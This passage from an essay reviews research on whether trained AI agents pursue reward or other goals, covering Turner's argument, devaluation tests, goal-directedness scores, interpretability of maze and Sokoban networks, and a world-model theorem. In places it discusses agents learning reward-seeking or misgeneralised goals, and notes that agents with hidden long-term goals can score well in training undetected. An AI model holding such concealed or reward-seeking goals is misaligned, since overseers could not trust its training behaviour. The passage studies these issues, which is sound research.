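Certain algorithms provably converge to a policy that maximises reward. Turner replies that the conditions for these proofs don't hold in realistic settings, since an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Another argument that trained agents seek reward is that training selects for agents that get a lot of it. But training selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward, such as reaching the only red object. Turner adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who mainly want to maximise it.

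The essay also claims that reward doesn't express how good an outcome is, which seems to contradict Abel and Ho's view that a reward function expresses a ranking of policies. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target state that an agent steers towards from a success metric that shapes the agent during learning. If an agent stops learning when it is deployed, it still steers towards a target state, but the success metric no longer shapes it. Abel and Ho describe what a success metric means, while Turner describes how it affects the agent. A reward function can rank policies for the designer without the trained policy representing that ranking.

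Critics have questioned how widely the argument applies. One early reply under the essay agreed that reinforcement learning probably doesn't produce policies that purely optimise anything, but pointed out that gradient descent does search for policies that achieve a lot of reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A planner that scores every candidate plan with its own reward function is a clear example, and it falls outside the essay's scope.

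Step 3 is also weaker for language models, which have already learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner noted in the essay that pretraining changes the starting point in ways he hadn't analysed. Training on a broad range of tasks could also favour reward-seeking, because working out what earns reward helps with every task, whereas recognising rubbish helps with only one. *Physics of RL* builds a toy model of how this might happen.

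*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that an agent that wants reward, one with a collection of learned habits and one with some unrelated long-term goal can all score well in training, so we can't tell from good performance which of them training has produced. CoinRun doesn't settle this either, because although its agent could see the coin and the wall, it never had to choose between finishing the task and getting the reward in some other way.

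### Making the outcome worthless

*Outcome devaluation* is a long-standing test in animal research of whether an action depends on the value of its outcome. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters make the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or, as *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes, by pairing the food with an unpleasant injection of lithium chloride. They then return the lever but deliver no food, so the rat can't learn from new outcomes that pressing has become pointless. If it presses less anyway, it must have connected the lever with the food and taken the food's new value into account.

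*Predictive representations* (2024), a review, traces the method to work by Adams and Dickinson in the early 1980s. It reports that moderately trained rats press less after devaluation, which counts as goal-directed behaviour, while extensively trained rats often keep pressing, which counts as habit. Disrupting the prefrontal cortex also makes behaviour more habitual, whereas disrupting the dorsolateral striatum leaves actions sensitive to devaluation.

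Many researchers model the goal-directed system as planning with a model of the world, and the habitual system as model-free learning, such as Q-learning. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that more recent accounts question this view of the habitual system, and link habits to how often an action has been repeated rather than to the rewards it earned.

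A fixed goal-conditioned policy usually fails the test. Suppose the grid agent goes to (1,2) to fetch parcels, and the parcels become worthless. Its inputs, the cell and the embedding, haven't changed, so it takes the same actions. A different embedding would change its actions at once, but then the sensitivity to value lies in whatever chooses the embedding. An agent with a forward-backward representation can pass if someone supplies the new rewards. A language model with fixed weights can also pass if its prompt includes the fact that the parcels are worthless. Passing depends on whether the policy's inputs reflect the change and whether the policy has learned to use that information.

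Failing the test is harder to interpret in a machine than in a rat. Experimenters know that a full rat values food less, but they can't make an artificial agent full. If the agent's learned goal is simply to be in (1,2), then making the parcels worthless doesn't devalue anything it was pursuing, and it is right to carry on. Abel and Ho describe a related manipulation, moving the water in a maze to a new place. If the animal has a chance to learn about the move, this avoids the problem, because it changes a fact about the world instead of the value of the outcome.

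### Scores for goal-directedness

Other tests give a score instead of a verdict. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is the improvement in prediction over assuming that the system acts at random:

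$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here $U$ is the utility function for the goal being tested. The sum runs over the agent's decisions $D$, each with $|D|$ options, and $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information on which the decision depends. For each level of success at $U$, from the worst to the best, the set $\Pi_U$ contains the policies that achieve that level and are otherwise as random as possible. Including every level allows for agents that pursue a goal imperfectly.

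In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure gives reliable failure the same score as reliable success.

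Doubling the utility function doesn't change the score, and it is always zero for things the agent can't affect. The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. In a grid with a cliff and wind, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region from one square to four, and an optimal policy's score fell. When many policies do well, success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal.

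The score depends heavily on which variables the researcher considers. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing its own actions, so the measure is informative only if $U$ is about something else, such as the resulting states. The score also describes behaviour only in a particular set of situations. On the CoinRun training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" predict the agent's behaviour about equally well, and only new levels can distinguish them. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that interventions might help to tell true goals from spurious ones.

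Langosco and colleagues use a similar comparison in a small grid to distinguish a wrong goal from no goal. They ask whether an agent's path is more likely if it is heading for some cell or following an arbitrary fixed policy. For an agent that kept going to the goal's old location, the probability that it was heading for a cell was 0.9999. For an agent that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point, the probability was 0.07. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that is easier to compute, based on whether a policy is close to optimal for many reward functions that reward only a few states.

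A low score on such measures may only mean that the agent is incompetent. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent with what it could do if it fully used its abilities:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi^* \in \Pi_c} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

$R_\pi$ is the agent's return, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the return from acting at random, and $\Pi_c$ is the set of policies with the same relevant abilities as the agent. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a noisy measuring tool. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model measures well enough to average 18 cm, and its actual towers average 17 cm. Its score is then (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.67.

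Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model could measure by giving it a separate task in which it only had to estimate one block's height. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but always chose the blocks it believed to be tallest. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before continuing.

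Most models fell short of a full score, especially on tasks that required gathering information. The models ranked similarly across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it", but still not as good as its abilities allowed. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score differently.

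Everitt and colleagues point out that they evaluate only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may stop measuring because it is also trying to be brief. A low score can therefore mean that the model makes little effort, or that its learned goal differs from the specified one.

The tests can also disagree about a single agent. Suppose a Q-learner and a planner with a stored destination both walk to (1,2) on a grid by the shortest route. Both get the highest possible MEG score for reaching (1,2) quickly and score 1 on Everitt and colleagues' measure. Devaluation could distinguish them, since only the planner can use a new value straight away. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that behavioural measures in general fail when goals are coarse or underspecified, when there is uncertainty, and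 when several agents interact.

### Looking inside the network

In one of the mazes in Langosco and colleagues' study, a piece of cheese was always in or near the top right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the corner anyway. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one such agent's network to look for its goals.

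They first examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Using three distances, such as the distance from the decision point to the cheese, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The learned goal thus depended partly on the situation, and the agent was more likely to go for nearby cheese.

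About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 map of activity, tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the point of decision in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the network's 32,768 activations at that stage often made the agent go to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese.

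This network receives no goal embedding, but it has developed an internal code that works like one. The code compactly represents a place, and changing the code changes the agent's destination. However, moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing the channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. The edits also worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner.

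Other networks contain plans as well as destinations. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a representation in the network that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead and has a causal effect on them. The agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute, and the plan gets longer and better over the first few steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) shows that researchers can read the plan directly from individual channels, without training a separate decoder.

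The evidence for language models is weaker so far. For the GPT-OSS-20B agent, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to the map researchers decoded from its activity. This suggests that many of its mistakes came from a wrong picture of the grid rather than from pursuing a different goal. A decoder could also predict the agent's next move with 66.5% accuracy after it reasoned, up from 41.5% before. But editing a single layer at the positions the decoders read from didn't change the agent's actions. They changed only when the researchers edited all layers at once, so the decoded map may be a by-product of whatever guides the agent.

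### What a capable agent must know

*General agents contain world models* is about what any policy must contain if it can achieve enough different goals, however it was built. The paper's environment is a fully observed Markov decision process without rewards, with finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other.

A basic goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A *sequential goal* lists several of these in order, and its *depth* $n$ is the length of the list. A *composite goal* offers a choice between sequential goals, any of which is enough. The agent is a deterministic policy that receives the history and a goal $\psi$. For every composite goal of depth up to $n$, it must satisfy

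$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \geq (1-\delta)\,\max_\pi P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

where $\delta$ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible policy. The theorem states that for $n > 1$, one can calculate estimates $\hat{P}$ of all the transition probabilities from the policy alone, with errors of at most

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

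The proof offers the agent choices between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. To illustrate, we can change the catapult example so that failed throws return the agent to (1,1) instead of dropping it into the pit. Each throw still lands the agent in (1,2) with probability 0.3. The agent must use the catapult ten times and aim for either at most $k$ successes or more than $k$, signalling its choice with its first move. More than $k$ successes is the likelier outcome for $k = 2$ (62%), and at most $k$ is likelier for $k = 3$ (65%). A competent agent therefore switches its choice between $k = 2$ and $k = 3$, which reveals that the catapult works about three times in ten.

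For a probability of 0.3 and an agent that never does worse than the best policy, the bound is 0.20 at depth 11 and 0.065 at depth 101. With a failure rate of 0.5, the bound at depth 101 is 0.092. Even an unreliable agent must therefore encode an accurate model if it can handle sufficiently deep goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the bound placed no limit on the error. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

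The theorem gives some support to Elliot and Fryer's clause that a goal represents a future object. An agent can hardly act for the sake of a future outcome without information about the effects of its actions, and the theorem proves that sufficiently capable agents have this information. But at depth 1 the bound is empty, so the theorem implies nothing about simple agents, such as a grid agent that can only reach one cell at a time. A second theorem shows that for agents that care only about the very next state, even an optimal policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

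The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would meet the theorem's conditions, and one could recover the transition probabilities from it, even though the table makes no predictions. Gallistel's standard also requires the agent to use this information in its decisions, and evidence of that must come from experiments such as those on the maze and Sokoban networks.

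The model describes the environment and is the same for every goal. The future object appears only in the formula $\psi$ that the agent receives, and the theorem assumes that the agent interprets this formula as its designers intended. If an agent had instead learned to head for the red cell, then however well it knew the environment, it would fail at many of the goals it was given, and the guarantee wouldn't apply to it.
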